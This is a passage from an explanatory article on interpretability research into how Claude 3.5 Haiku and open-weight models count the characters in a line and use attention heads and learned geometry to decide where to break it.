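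The assumption can fail if distance is simply the difference between two numbers. In GPT-2's vectors for the years of the twentieth century, the years were almost perfectly in order along the curve but unevenly spaced, with recent years further apart. When Modell and colleagues instead measured time as the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2, the correlation between distance in time and length along the curve was 0.99. They did not test character counts. The widening features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that its curve is uneven too, with successive character counts closer together towards the end of a long line.

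### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether later layers use this geometry, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the leading principal components of the average vectors in a single early layer. Ablation can also remove unrelated information, since a model can store it in the same directions. They argue that this is less likely here, because features share directions most easily when they are rarely active, and almost every token has a character count. The result supports their argument, since the ablation impaired the model's predictions of newlines but had little effect on its predictions of ordinary words, which should also have suffered if the subspace had held much else.

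Substituting the average vector for another character count is a more precise test. The researchers did this in three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens of the aluminum prompt, "also" and "called", because the attribution graph showed position features at both. To keep the counts consistent, they set the one at "also" six characters lower than the one at "called". The real gap is seven with the space, but a difference of one character is well within the noise. The word "aluminum." should fit once the substituted count is 40 or less, and the substitution changed the model's choice.

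The substituted averages came from tokens throughout the dataset, in passages unrelated to chemistry. Later layers must therefore use a code for position that is much the same across texts.

Like a probe, the test can't show that the code measures position in characters rather than tokens, since swapping the averages changes both counts. The averages also carry some information about line width, because only wide documents contain high counts. The evidence for characters is that the attention heads that build the curve correct for token length.

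Todd and colleagues ran similar tests on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the effect depended on which directions they removed. At layer 5, the average vectors form a helix in their top three principal components: two components rotate and the third rises almost steadily. Removing these three components raised the error at a line width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. The researchers also defined a helix by three probes, two trained on waves and one on the count itself, but removing the probes' directions made little difference at the widths used to fit them.

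Copying the probe-defined coordinates from an improved version of the model into the original also had little effect, reducing the average error only from 13.5 to 12.9. Recovering about two thirds of the improvement required copying 1,024 directions. This is probably because a probe finds weights that predict the count, which need not match the directions in which the model's vectors vary most, so later layers can still get the count from the other directions. Gurnee and colleagues instead removed principal components, which had a large effect in Llama too.

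### The comparison with place cells

Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten count features divide up a line of text much as place cells divide up a straight track. Place cells are neurons in mice and other mammals that fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. On a track, each cell covers one stretch and neighbouring stretches overlap, so the activity of the whole group indicates where the animal is. Gurnee and colleagues also compare the features' widening ranges with number perception in biological brains, where responses become broader as numbers get larger.

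Count features and place cells have similar response curves, but there are simpler explanations for this than a shared mechanism. Overlapping detectors are a good way to cover any continuous range, and some image-recognition networks use them to cover the orientations of curved lines. A place cell is also a physical unit that researchers can record from, whereas a count feature is a direction that a second network found. The same vectors can also be described as a single curve, without dividing them into units. Gurnee and colleagues themselves call the analogies imperfect.

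Another difference is that an animal updates its estimate of its position as it moves and can correct it against landmarks, while a transformer has no movement to track and must work out the count at every token by attending to earlier text.

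## How attention adds up the characters in a line

Attention is poorly suited to counting because it averages instead of adding. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so its output is a weighted average of what it copies from the tokens it attends to. If a head spread its attention evenly over the tokens since the last newline and copied the length of each, it would output the average token length, which is about the same after five tokens as after twenty-five.

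*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves a general version of this. If a transformer has no information about the order of its tokens, attention preserves the ratio between different tokens but not how many there are, so "10" and "1100" get the same representation. In *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), a head with uniform attention outputs the proportion of tokens up to position $i$ that have some property, which is $C/(i+1)$ when $C$ tokens have it and positions start at 0.

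An attention head can count tokens if one of the tokens it attends to is always present and always contributes the same value. As other tokens accumulate, that token's share of the attention shrinks, so the share indicates how many there are. Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, use this to prove that one head can compute a token's position without position encoding. The head attends equally to every token so far, copies a 1 from the start token and a 0 from every other token, and so outputs $1/t$ at position $t$.

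Trained networks also benefit from such a token. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that adding a start token fixed severe counting failures in two types of transformer but helped less on inputs outside the training range. In *Contextual Counting* (2024), a small transformer trained to count the 1s in each region of a sequence learned to attend to the 1s in the relevant region and to the start token, which served as a constant.

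An *attention sink* is a token that absorbs attention by default. In GPT-2, it is usually the first token of the whole text. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces this to a fixed vector that each head adds to all its queries (the vectors it computes from the current token to decide where to attend). The first position matches this vector well, so it gets a high score whatever the current token is. Counting along a line requires the newline to be the sink, because the count restarts there. The sink must therefore be tied to a particular token instead of a fixed position, as it is in other models. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026), moving the start token from position 0 to position 8 moved the sink with it.

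### A counter with one head

Gurnee and colleagues introduce their account of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a toy model that counts characters with a single head. At the newline, the head puts all its attention on the newline itself. Each later token takes a fixed share $\alpha$, so after $j$ tokens the newline keeps $1-\alpha j$. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and every other token contributes a vector in the same direction $u$, scaled by the token's length $\ell_i$. The output is then

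$$(1-\alpha j)\cdot 0 + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{j}\ell_i u = \alpha c\,u$$

where $c$ is the character count. The average has become a sum, because the newline takes up whatever attention the other tokens don't use.

Here is the toy model applied to the last line of the aluminum prompt, with $\alpha = 0.1$. The table assumes that each word and the space before it form one token, and that the comma is a separate token.

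| Token | Length | Attention left on the newline | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| element | 7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| with | 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| atomic | 7 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| number | 7 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| , | 1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| also | 5 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| called | 7 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

Dividing the last output by 0.1 gives 42, the correct count. Two more tokens would reduce the newline's attention weight to zero, and an eleventh would bring the total weight to 1.1, but attention weights must sum to 1. The toy model therefore works only for lines of up to $1/\alpha$ tokens. On longer lines the head is averaging again, and its output stays near the average token length however long the line gets.

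A smaller $\alpha$ extends the range but weakens the signal. Tokens average about 4.5 characters, so a line of 150 characters has about 33 tokens, and $\alpha$ could be no more than 0.03. One extra character would then change the output by 0.03 instead of 0.1, so noise could more easily hide the difference.

Keeping each token's share of attention fixed is also hard. Suppose the newline's weight before normalisation is $R$ times that of an ordinary token. After $j$ ordinary tokens, softmax gives each of them a share of $1/(R+j)$, which shrinks as the line grows unless $R$ falls by 1 with each new token. To hold the share at 0.1, $R$ has to drop from 9 after the first token to 1 after the ninth, so the newline's score must depend on how far back it is.

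Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each vector that a head compares by an angle that depends on its token's position. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this lets a head attend according to the number of tokens between two positions. Gurnee and colleagues describe where Haiku's heads attend but do not explain how the heads measure this distance.

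Even within its range, the toy model represents the count only by a vector's length, most of which normalisation would discard.

### How the first layer estimates the count

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, five attention heads in layer 0, the first layer, do most of the early counting. One attends mainly to the previous token. The other four use the newline as an attention sink, each for a different stretch of the line.

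Two numbers, $s_h$ and $r_h$, describe such a head $h$. For the first $s_h$ tokens of a line, the head attends only to the newline. After that, it spreads its attention over up to $r_h$ recent tokens, and the newline's share gradually falls. The attention left on the newline therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line has so far.

The head's OV circuit converts this into characters by assuming an average token length $\mu_c$ of about 4:

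| Where the head attends | Position in the line | Count that the head favours |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newline | Up to about $s_h$ tokens | $s_h \times \mu_c$ |
| The newline and other tokens | In between | A mixture of the two estimates |
| Only other tokens | At least $s_h + r_h$ tokens | $(s_h + r_h) \times \mu_c$ |

In Haiku, the number of tokens provides a first estimate, which the OV circuit then corrects for token length. It raises the estimate if the tokens in the window are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter. In the toy model, by contrast, token lengths determine the entire count.

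Gurnee and colleagues read this correction from the model's weights. For each token length $t$, they took the average embedding $E_t$, passed it through a head's OV matrices and compared the result with the probe vector $P_c$ for each character count:

$$P_c^T W_{OV} E_t$$

A positive value means that attending to a token of length $t$ favours a count of $c$, and a negative value means the opposite. In all four heads, the effect switches direction at a token length of about 4. The same calculation for the newline's embedding gives the estimate that the head writes when it attends only to the newline.

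This is good evidence because a layer 0 head works on the embeddings before any other layer has added to them. We wouldn't expect a head that only counted tokens to treat long and short tokens in opposite ways. But the calculation uses averages, so it can't show how accurately a head corrects for any particular token.

Most of the heads also give more attention to longer tokens, so a long word probably takes more attention away from the newline than a short one does. This would adjust the count in the right direction even without the correction from the OV circuit.

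### One head in detail

Gurnee and colleagues describe L0H1 (head 1 in layer 0) more fully than any other head. It attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens.

When L0H1 attends to the newline, its output boosts character counts from 5 to 20 and suppresses counts from 30 to 80. The newline is one of the four tokens and has no width, so the line's length comes from at most three others, which usually take up about 15 characters and seldom reach 30.

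Once L0H1 no longer attends to the newline, it defaults to a count of about 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each. The general formula gives a similar figure, since four tokens plus a window of four to eight tokens, at four characters each, make 32 to 48 characters. The head then corrects this default for the length of the tokens in its window. If they are shorter than four characters, it boosts counts from 10 to 35 and suppresses those above 40. Tokens of five or more characters have the reverse effect. If attention is split between the newline and other tokens, the output is a mixture in proportion to the split.

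These rules work well on the aluminum prompt. After "atomic", the third token, L0H1 should still attend to the newline and favour a count of 5 to 20 characters. The true count is 19. By "called", the eighth token, most of its attention should have moved to the words, which makes its default estimate 40 characters. The line's tokens average just over five characters, so the correction should raise that estimate slightly. The true count is 42.

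Twenty tokens into a line, L0H1 would still have a default of 40 characters, while the true count would be around 90. The head separates the start of a line from the rest but can't track how far along the line a later token is. Gurnee and colleagues compare each head's work to classification. Heads with longer sinks distinguish positions further along, and the model needs their combined output to cover the whole line.

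### How straight outputs add up to a curve

If the outputs of one layer 0 head are averaged by character count and plotted in the leading directions of the count probes, they lie almost on a straight line. This follows from how attention works. Let $w$ be the attention on the newline, $n$ the vector that the head writes for the newline, and $t$ the vector that it writes for an average token. The head's output is then roughly

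$$wn + (1-w)t$$

As $w$ falls from 1 to 0, the output moves in a straight line from $n$ to $t$. Corrections for long and short tokens shift individual outputs but partly cancel in the average.

The sum of several heads' outputs can follow a bent path, even if each output moves in a straight line, because the outputs change over different ranges of tokens. Suppose head A's output goes from 0 to 1 in one direction between the fourth and eighth tokens, and head B's does the same at right angles between the eighth and twelfth. Their sum starts at (0, 0), turns a corner at (1, 0) on the eighth token and ends at (1, 1). If the two ranges overlap, the corner becomes a smooth curve. Adding heads with outputs in other directions adds more bends.

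One attention head could not produce this curve from the embeddings alone, because its output is a weighted combination of linearly transformed inputs and can't add curvature that the inputs lack. An MLP layer could add curvature, but Haiku's MLP layers contribute much less to the count than its attention heads do. This is why the model needs a group of heads even to count characters.

Gurnee and colleagues added the five heads' outputs, compared the sum with the 150 count probes and predicted the count whose probe responded most strongly. These predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.93.

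### How the second layer refines the estimate

The heads in layer 1 also adjust the count according to the lengths of the tokens they attend to, and they can use the count estimate that each of those tokens carries from layer 0. The researchers confirmed this by passing the layer 0 count probes through the layer 1 heads' OV matrices and comparing the results with the layer 1 probes. Because the inputs to these heads already lie on a curve, each head's output is curved too.

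Using eleven heads across the two layers raises the $R^2$ from 0.93 to 0.97. The unexplained variance falls from 7 to 3 percent, so the typical error shrinks by about a third. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, the typical error would fall from about 11 characters to 7.5.

Earlier estimates are probably useful because their errors differ. The count at "also" should be seven less than the count at "called", so a head that combines estimates from several nearby tokens can average out some of the error. This explanation fits the weights, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test it separately. Open models seem to build up the count more slowly. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found that the count was easiest to read at layers between 3 and 18, depending on the model, and Todd and colleagues found a peak at layer 5 in Llama-3.1-8B.

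This account leaves out the MLP layers. Gurnee and colleagues justify the omission by showing that attention heads affect the representation of the count four times as much as MLP layers do. If the two effects add, the MLPs still contribute about a fifth of the total.

The accuracy of the heads is better evidence that attention can count the characters without help from MLP layers. The five heads in layer 0 reach an $R^2$ of 0.93, and no MLP layer comes before them. The figure of 0.97 is weaker evidence because the layer 1 heads may also use information from the layer 0 MLP. Both figures concern only the character count, so MLP layers could still matter a great deal for the decision to break the line.

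### Why token position is not enough

Researchers had already studied how language models track position, but mostly the position of a *token* in the whole text. GPT-2 has 1,024 learned position vectors, one for each place in its input, and adds the relevant one to each token's embedding. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that these vectors form a helix in the smallest GPT-2 model, and that three dimensions capture 90 percent of their variance. The helix was clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted.

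The shape resembles Haiku's curve for character counts, but GPT-2 looks up a stored vector for each position and uses the same vectors in every text. Haiku has to compute the character count each time, because it depends on where the last newline was and which words followed it.

Models can also represent token positions without stored vectors. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) trained two 125-million-parameter models, one with position encodings and one without, and found neurons that respond to position in both. The model without encodings lacked the neurons whose activity oscillates with position, which help to locate a token accurately. Its neurons encoded simpler distinctions, such as whether the position is above or below some value.

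A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and this alone provides some information about position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* points out that softmax divides by a sum that has more terms for later tokens, so the sum depends on position even if the scores do not. Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof uses the same effect.

To find the position in a line, a model can first subtract the newline's token position from the current token's, which gives the number of tokens since the newline. But lines with the same number of tokens can have different numbers of characters. Under the same assumption as before, "element with atomic number 13, also called" and "it is up to us to do so" both have eight tokens, but the first is 42 characters long and the second is 23. In a document with a line width of 50, "aluminum." would fit after the second but not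 the first. No position code, however precise, can distinguish these lines, because the difference is in the lengths of their tokens.

By a rough calculation, a model that counted only tokens could still predict the character count with an $R^2$ of about 0.94, similar to that of Haiku's five layer 0 heads. It would multiply the number of tokens by the average token length. The calculation assumes that token lengths average 4.5 characters with a standard deviation of 2.5, that they vary independently, and that character counts from 1 to 150 are equally common.

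The evidence that Haiku corrects for token length therefore comes from the OV weights and the accuracy after layer 1, not from the $R^2$ of those heads. The token-only estimate in this calculation would typically be off by about 10 characters, twice the error of the probes on Haiku's residual stream.

### Measuring a finished line

The model also has to measure the lines that have already ended, since they are its only evidence of the line width. It appears to do this similarly, by counting the characters between consecutive newlines, but with a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is probably because the current token at the end of a line is itself a newline, so a head that treats the nearest newline as its sink would attend to that token and measure nothing. The heads that measure finished lines have to attend to the previous newline, and certain other delimiters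 can draw their attention away from it.

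## How the model detects the end of the line and decides to break it

To place a line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku must first work out how many characters remain in the line. It does this by comparing the current line's character count, held in the vector at the current token, with the lengths of earlier lines, held in the vectors at the newlines that ended them. It must then compare the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word, which it has not yet written.

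### The line width

Gurnee and colleagues found a family of features that activate on newline tokens according to the length of the line just ended. Each feature covers a range of lengths, and neighbouring ranges overlap, as with the features for character count. To the researchers' surprise, ordinary words do not carry this information.

A single finished line only gives bounds on the line width, so a good estimate requires several lines. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model might use the longest line so far, or a moving average weighted toward recent lines, but they did not test either.

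The longest line is a better estimate of the width than an average, as long as the width never changes. The first four lines of the Gettysburg example are 34, 40, 39 and 37 characters long, so the longest gives the correct width of 40, while a plain average gives 37.5. A short line at the end of a paragraph also lowers an average but leaves the maximum unchanged. But if a document switches from 80-character lines to a long quotation wrapped at 40, the maximum stays at 80 while a moving average gradually falls. Such a document would be a good test of which method Haiku uses. The aluminum prompt can't distinguish the two methods, because its earlier lines are 49 and 47 characters long, which gives estimates of 49 and about 48, and at either width "tin" fits and "aluminum." does not.

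Haiku might also combine the lengths of earlier lines as it compares them with the current count, without ever computing a single width. The attention heads that detect the end of the line make this comparison using the lengths stored at newlines, and a head can attend to several newlines at once.

Todd and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B places line breaks much less accurately at the start of a document than later on. Its average error was 32.9 characters when it had seen only one to three earlier lines, against 13.5 characters overall. The error also grew with the line width. A small amount of training on wrapped text cut the error after one to three lines to 6.8 characters, so errors this large are avoidable even in short contexts. Part of that improvement may have come from learning to expect wrapped text, because a single newline can mark either a line limit or the end of a paragraph,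 and the extra training contained only wrapped documents.

### How a boundary head compares count and width

Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads* make the comparison. They found the first one through the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, where several arrows ran from the previous newline to the features that predict a new one. To learn why a head attended to that newline, they broke its attention score down into contributions from pairs of features. The largest contributors were a feature at the newline for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and a feature at the current token for a character count of 35 to 50.

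This suggested that the head matches counts with widths, but only for one prompt and one pair of features. To test the idea across the whole range, the researchers trained 150 probes for line width, like the 150 they already had for character count. They multiplied the count probes by the head's $W_Q$ matrix and the width probes by its $W_K$ matrix, which puts both in the space where the head compares them. Then they measured the cosine similarity of every count with every width:

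| Where the probes meet | Width that best matches a count of $i$ | Highest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | $i$ | About 0.25 |
| QK space of the boundary head | Slightly more than $i$ | About 1 |
| QK space of a random head in the same layer | No clear match | Almost no pattern |

A cosine of 0.25 is an angle of about 76 degrees, so even matching counts and widths point in quite different directions in the residual stream. Other components can therefore read one without picking up much of the other. In the boundary head's QK space, the angle is close to zero. The head's matrices map the two curves into the same small space and rotate one relative to the other, so that a count of 42, for example, lines up with a width somewhat above 42.

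The attention head attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. It uses the same learned weights to make the comparison at any width in the range, so one head can handle both a narrow email and a wide source file.

The same mechanism works for other separators, such as a double newline or a vertical bar. The QK circuit detects that the end of the line is near, and the OV circuit separately copies the kind of separator the document uses.

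### Why a rotation works

The simplest code for this places each count and width on a circle, with $\theta$ degrees per character. A rotation by $\theta\epsilon$ degrees then has the same effect as adding $\epsilon$ characters, whatever the starting count. If a boundary head rotates the count in this way, a token with count $c$ gives a newline with width $w$ the score

$$\cos\big(\theta(w-c-\epsilon)\big)$$

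which peaks when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width.

The table below uses a $\theta$ of 2 degrees and an $\epsilon$ of 8 characters, so the head rotates the count by 16 degrees. This $\theta$ is realistic, since T-Tech measured an average turn of 1.94 degrees per character in Llama-3.1-8B. The last column averages the scores from this circle and a second one, which lies in two more dimensions and turns four times as fast.

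| Count | Width | Characters remaining | Score, one circle | Score, two circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 92 | 100 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 34 | 50 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.72 | −0.14 |
| 49 | 100 | 51 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

With one circle, the head gives the right answer at both widths, but its peak is blunt. The score falls by only 4 percent between 8 and 16 characters remaining. Adding the faster circle makes the peak much sharper, which is one benefit of the extra dimensions in Haiku's curve. It also introduces ringing, in which the score is below zero at 30 characters remaining but rises again to a false peak at 51.

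Softmax makes the ringing mostly harmless because attention weights depend on the exponential of the score, so a modest difference in score produces a large difference in weight. If the head multiplies its scores by 10, the newline's weight before normalisation is about 130 times as large at a perfect match as at the false peak of 0.52.

A one-dimensional code has no such peak, because the head would only multiply the two numbers. Even if it could shift each number first, its score would rise or fall steadily as the line filled up.

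### Why one boundary head is not enough

A boundary head's response rises and then falls as the line fills up, so the same output can occur on both sides of the peak. In Haiku, the head that Gurnee and colleagues call head 0 gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. "aluminum." fits in 17 characters but not in 5, so a model with only this head would often break lines in the wrong place.

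A second head with a different offset removes the ambiguity. Suppose head A's response peaks at 1 when 11 characters remain and falls by 0.1 for each character more or fewer. It then gives 0.4 with either 5 or 17 characters remaining. If head B has the same shape but peaks at 3, it gives 0.8 at 5 and 0 at 17, so the two outputs together distinguish 5 from 17.

Precision is a further reason for having several heads. Near the top of a rounded peak, a head's output hardly changes from one character to the next, so it can't separate neighbouring values there. The researchers plotted the outputs of three boundary heads from the same layer and found that each changes most in a different range:

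| Head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

Head 0 is nearly flat between 10 and 15, as it would be if it peaked in that range, while the other two heads change quickly there. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, for the same reason as with the counting heads in layer 0. The three outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced points. These two dimensions capture 92 percent of the variation in the representation of characters remaining, whereas representing character count in Haiku takes six. Fewer dimensions are enough because the researchers studied only values of characters remaining below 40, while the character count runs to 150.

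After finding the first head, they reasoned that a single head could not produce a curved output, so they predicted that there were others and then found them. Haiku has sets of boundary heads in several layers, usually about three to a set and with similar offsets relative to each other. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a similar trio in Llama-3.1-70B.

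Some of Haiku's boundary heads don't shift the count upwards. The paper shows one that aligns each count with an equal width and another that aligns it with a slightly *smaller* width. The second head attends most to a newline when the current line is already longer than the line that newline ended. This can still be useful because it often happens well before the limit. In the Gettysburg example, the second line passes the length of the first with six characters left before the limit.

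The outputs of these heads activate a set of boundary features, each of which responds to a certain distance from the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to boundary cells, neurons in mammals that fire when the animal is at a particular distance from a wall.

### Changing the characters remaining

The researchers tested this representation with the same two methods they used for character count. When they ablated the two-dimensional subspace, the model's error rose sharply where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere.

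They also changed the count of characters remaining, which is eight at the last token of the aluminum prompt, to other values. Since "aluminum." needs ten characters, the model should stop predicting a newline once the count reaches ten. The newline prediction did shift up or down depending on the substituted value.

The earlier substitution changed the model's count of the characters already on the line, and this one changed its estimate of the characters remaining. Both affected the decision to break the line, as we would expect if the model computes the characters remaining from the count and uses the result to decide. Neither experiment measured whether changing the count also changes the vector for characters remaining. The evidence for that link comes from the boundary heads' weights and the attribution graph.

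### Whether the next word fits

The boundary features appear about a third of the way through the model. They respond the same way whether the next word is "tin" or "aluminum", so a later step must account for that word's length.

In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, a late-layer feature has the most influence on the output. It is active when the next word would run past the line width, and it makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two largest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues call such features *break predictors*. They also found *break suppressors*, which are active when the next word only just fits and make a newline less likely. Both kinds include different features for different combinations of word length and remaining space.

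To find the geometry behind these features, the researchers averaged the model's vectors at about 90 percent of its depth. They computed one average for each number of characters remaining on the line and one for each length of the next token, both from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and each bends only moderately.

This arrangement makes the decision easy to compute. As a simplification, suppose that the model represents $i$ characters remaining as $i$ steps in one direction $e$, and a next word of length $j$ as $j$ steps in a perpendicular direction $f$. The residual stream adds them:

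$$i\,e + j\,f$$

A read-out in the direction $e-f$ then gives $i-j$. If the result is zero or more the word fits, and if it is negative the line must break. (The paper prints $i-j \geq 0$ as the condition for a break, but that is the condition for the word to fit.)

If both numbers used the same direction, the sum would be $i+j$, which is the same for a ten-character word with eight characters left as for an eight-character word with ten left. Opposite directions would give the right difference, but later layers could not recover either number from it. The separate numbers have other uses. For instance, some break predictors and suppressors also lower the probability of all long tokens. If the model is wrong about both the next word and the newline, whatever comes instead must still be short enough to fit.

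Subtraction works at this stage because both numbers are in the vector at the current token, so a later layer can read a weighted sum of them directly. The boundary heads could not use subtraction because the count and the width start out at different tokens, and an attention score multiplies vectors.

To check the geometry, the researchers added every vector for characters remaining to every vector for next-token length and plotted the sums in three dimensions. A plane separates the pairs where the next token fits on the line from those where it doesn't. The same plane predicted newlines in real text with an AUC of 0.91. This means that it correctly ranks a random token that comes just before a newline against a random token that doesn't 91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

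Two sources of error lower this figure, and the paper does not separate them. Three dimensions only approximate the model's vectors, and Haiku sometimes predicts a different word from the one that comes next. The averages have a related weakness, because the researchers sorted tokens by the length of the word that followed, not of the word that the model predicted. They also report no intervention on the plane itself. So there is good evidence that the information is laid out in a way that makes the decision easy, but weaker evidence that the late layers use exactly this plane.

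### Aluminum and tin

The two versions of the running example differ only in the atomic number, 13 or 50, which takes up two characters either way. The whole first part of the computation should therefore come out the same:

| Step | Atomic number 13 | Atomic number 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths of the earlier lines | 49 and 47 | 49 and 47 |
| Character count at "called" | 42 | 42 |
| Characters remaining, at a width of 50 | 8 | 8 |
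| Next word | "aluminum." | "tin" |
| Characters needed, with the space | 10 | 4 |
| Remaining minus needed | −2 | 4 |
| Correct next token | Newline | "tin" |

The difference comes entirely from the planned word. With atomic number 13, the "aluminum" feature and the boundary feature together activate the break predictor, which promotes a newline. The paper does not include an attribution graph for the version with atomic number 50, but its description of the features suggests that break predictors should stay inactive there because "tin" fits. Break suppressors may also contribute little, since they respond to words that barely fit and "tin" leaves four characters to spare.

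Haiku's tokenizer represents a capitalized word such as "Aluminum" as a marker for the capital followed by the lower-case word. The marker has no width, so a model that used only the width of the next token would output the marker even when the word after it was too long for the line. Some break predictors avoid this mistake by also responding to the marker when its word is too long to fit.

### Lines that end early

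A line break also limits how short the next word can be. If a line ends *c* characters short of the line width, the next word must be at least *c* letters long, because a shorter word would have fit on that line with a space before it. The fourth line of the Gettysburg example ends three characters short, and the next word is "men", the shortest length the rule allows. The line in the aluminum prompt ends eight characters short, which rules out "tin" but not "aluminum."

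Gurnee and colleagues found a family of features that responds to how many characters were left when a line ended. These features do little for placing line breaks, but they help the model predict the first word of the next line. The number of characters left is the line width minus the length of the line just finished, so the model needs information about the width from at least one other line to compute it.

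Anyone browsing the texts on which these features are active could easily mistake them for general newline features. The researchers found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines or wrapped text, and could tell them apart only after measuring their activity on text with known widths.

### What remains unexplained

The plane compares the space left with the length of the next *token*, but the model has to fit whole words. Suppose eight characters remain and the next word is "dictionaries", which GPT models split into "diction" and "aries". The first token and its space take up eight characters, so the word fits by the plane's rule. But the whole word and its space need thirteen, so the line should break. The aluminum prompt has a mild version of this problem if the full stop is a separate token, since the word and its space need nine characters and the full stop makes it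 ten. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Haiku must have another mechanism, which they could not see, for words of several tokens.

It is also unclear how the model handles several candidates for the next word. Suppose that "aluminum." and "tin" were equally likely and that eight characters remained on the line. The best prediction would give "tin" and a newline a probability of 0.5 each, because "aluminum." doesn't fit and all its probability should move to the newline. If the model instead compared the remaining room with the candidates' average length, which is seven characters counting the space before each word, it would treat the next word as fitting and give the newline very little probability.

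Haiku does not seem to simply transfer probability to the newline from each word that is too long to fit. The researchers compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. If Haiku only transferred probability from the overlong words, the other words should have had the same probabilities in both cases, but the predictions were quite different. This is suggestive but not decisive, because removing the newlines also makes the text look like a different kind of document, which could itself change the predictions.

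Another gap is how the model handles uncertainty in its count. If it estimates that eight characters remain but could be off by several, its decision should be less confident than if the count were exact. The length of a vector within the counting subspace may reflect confidence, but the researchers did not examine whether it affects the newline prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues also did not study how Haiku adapts when the line width changes partway through a document, or how it treats material such as LaTeX footnotes and Markdown links. Some printed text has no fixed limit on characters per line. In most book typefaces an "m" is wider than an "i", so two full lines of the same printed width can contain different numbers of characters. The researchers point out that a model could in principle infer that a text came from such a source and measure its lines in pixels, but they did not look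 for this in Haiku.

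## Whether other language models count in the same way

Most of the mechanism described so far was found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights only Anthropic can inspect. Other researchers can check the findings in models with public weights. Gurnee and colleagues published attribution graphs of a line-breaking prompt for two such models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, but did not analyse the graphs in the paper. Since then, T-Tech has compared five families of open models, and Todd and colleagues have studied Llama-3.1-8B in more depth.

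### Which open models break lines correctly

T-Tech researchers Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky published their comparison in February 2026. They chose 1,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, that had no newlines and would fill at least ten lines when wrapped at 150 characters. They wrapped each document at that width and checked whether the model's most likely next token at the end of each line was a newline. Some tokenizers have tokens that combine a newline with spaces or other characters, so they accepted any token containing a newline.

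| Models | Line ends where the model predicted a newline |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all four sizes | 12.3 to 19.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 60.7 to 67.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 63.9 to 75.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.1 to 78.1% |

Size helps within a family, most clearly between the two Pythia models, but it doesn't explain the differences between families. GPT-2 XL scored 19.7 percent and Pythia-410m scored 63.8 percent, even though GPT-2 XL has almost four times as many parameters. T-Tech thinks the training data is the likely reason. But the two models also encode position differently, GPT-2 with stored position vectors and Pythia with rotary encoding, and the comparison can't separate these two explanations.

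Even a perfect counter would score below 100 percent on this test. If six characters remain and the next word could be "of" or "through", the model may reasonably predict "of" and be wrong whenever the text continues with "through". The test also looks only at places where a line ends, so a model that predicted a newline after every word would score 100 percent.

### What the probes found

T-Tech also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the character count, and ran PCA on the average vector for each count at the layer where the probe did best.

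| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance of the averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

These results differ from Haiku's in that the probes are less accurate (Haiku's had an $R^2$ of 0.985), the best layer is never one of the first two, and three components are usually enough, whereas Haiku needed six. In Llama, the fourth to sixth components together add less than one percentage point.

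The probe scores do not reliably predict how well a model breaks lines. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher $R^2$ than Pythia-410m but found little more than half as many line ends. Gemma-3-4B has the second-lowest $R^2$ in the table, although every Gemma 3 model that T-Tech tested found at least 63.9 percent of line ends. A model may represent the count fairly accurately but fail at a later step, such as inferring the line width, or it may represent the count in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

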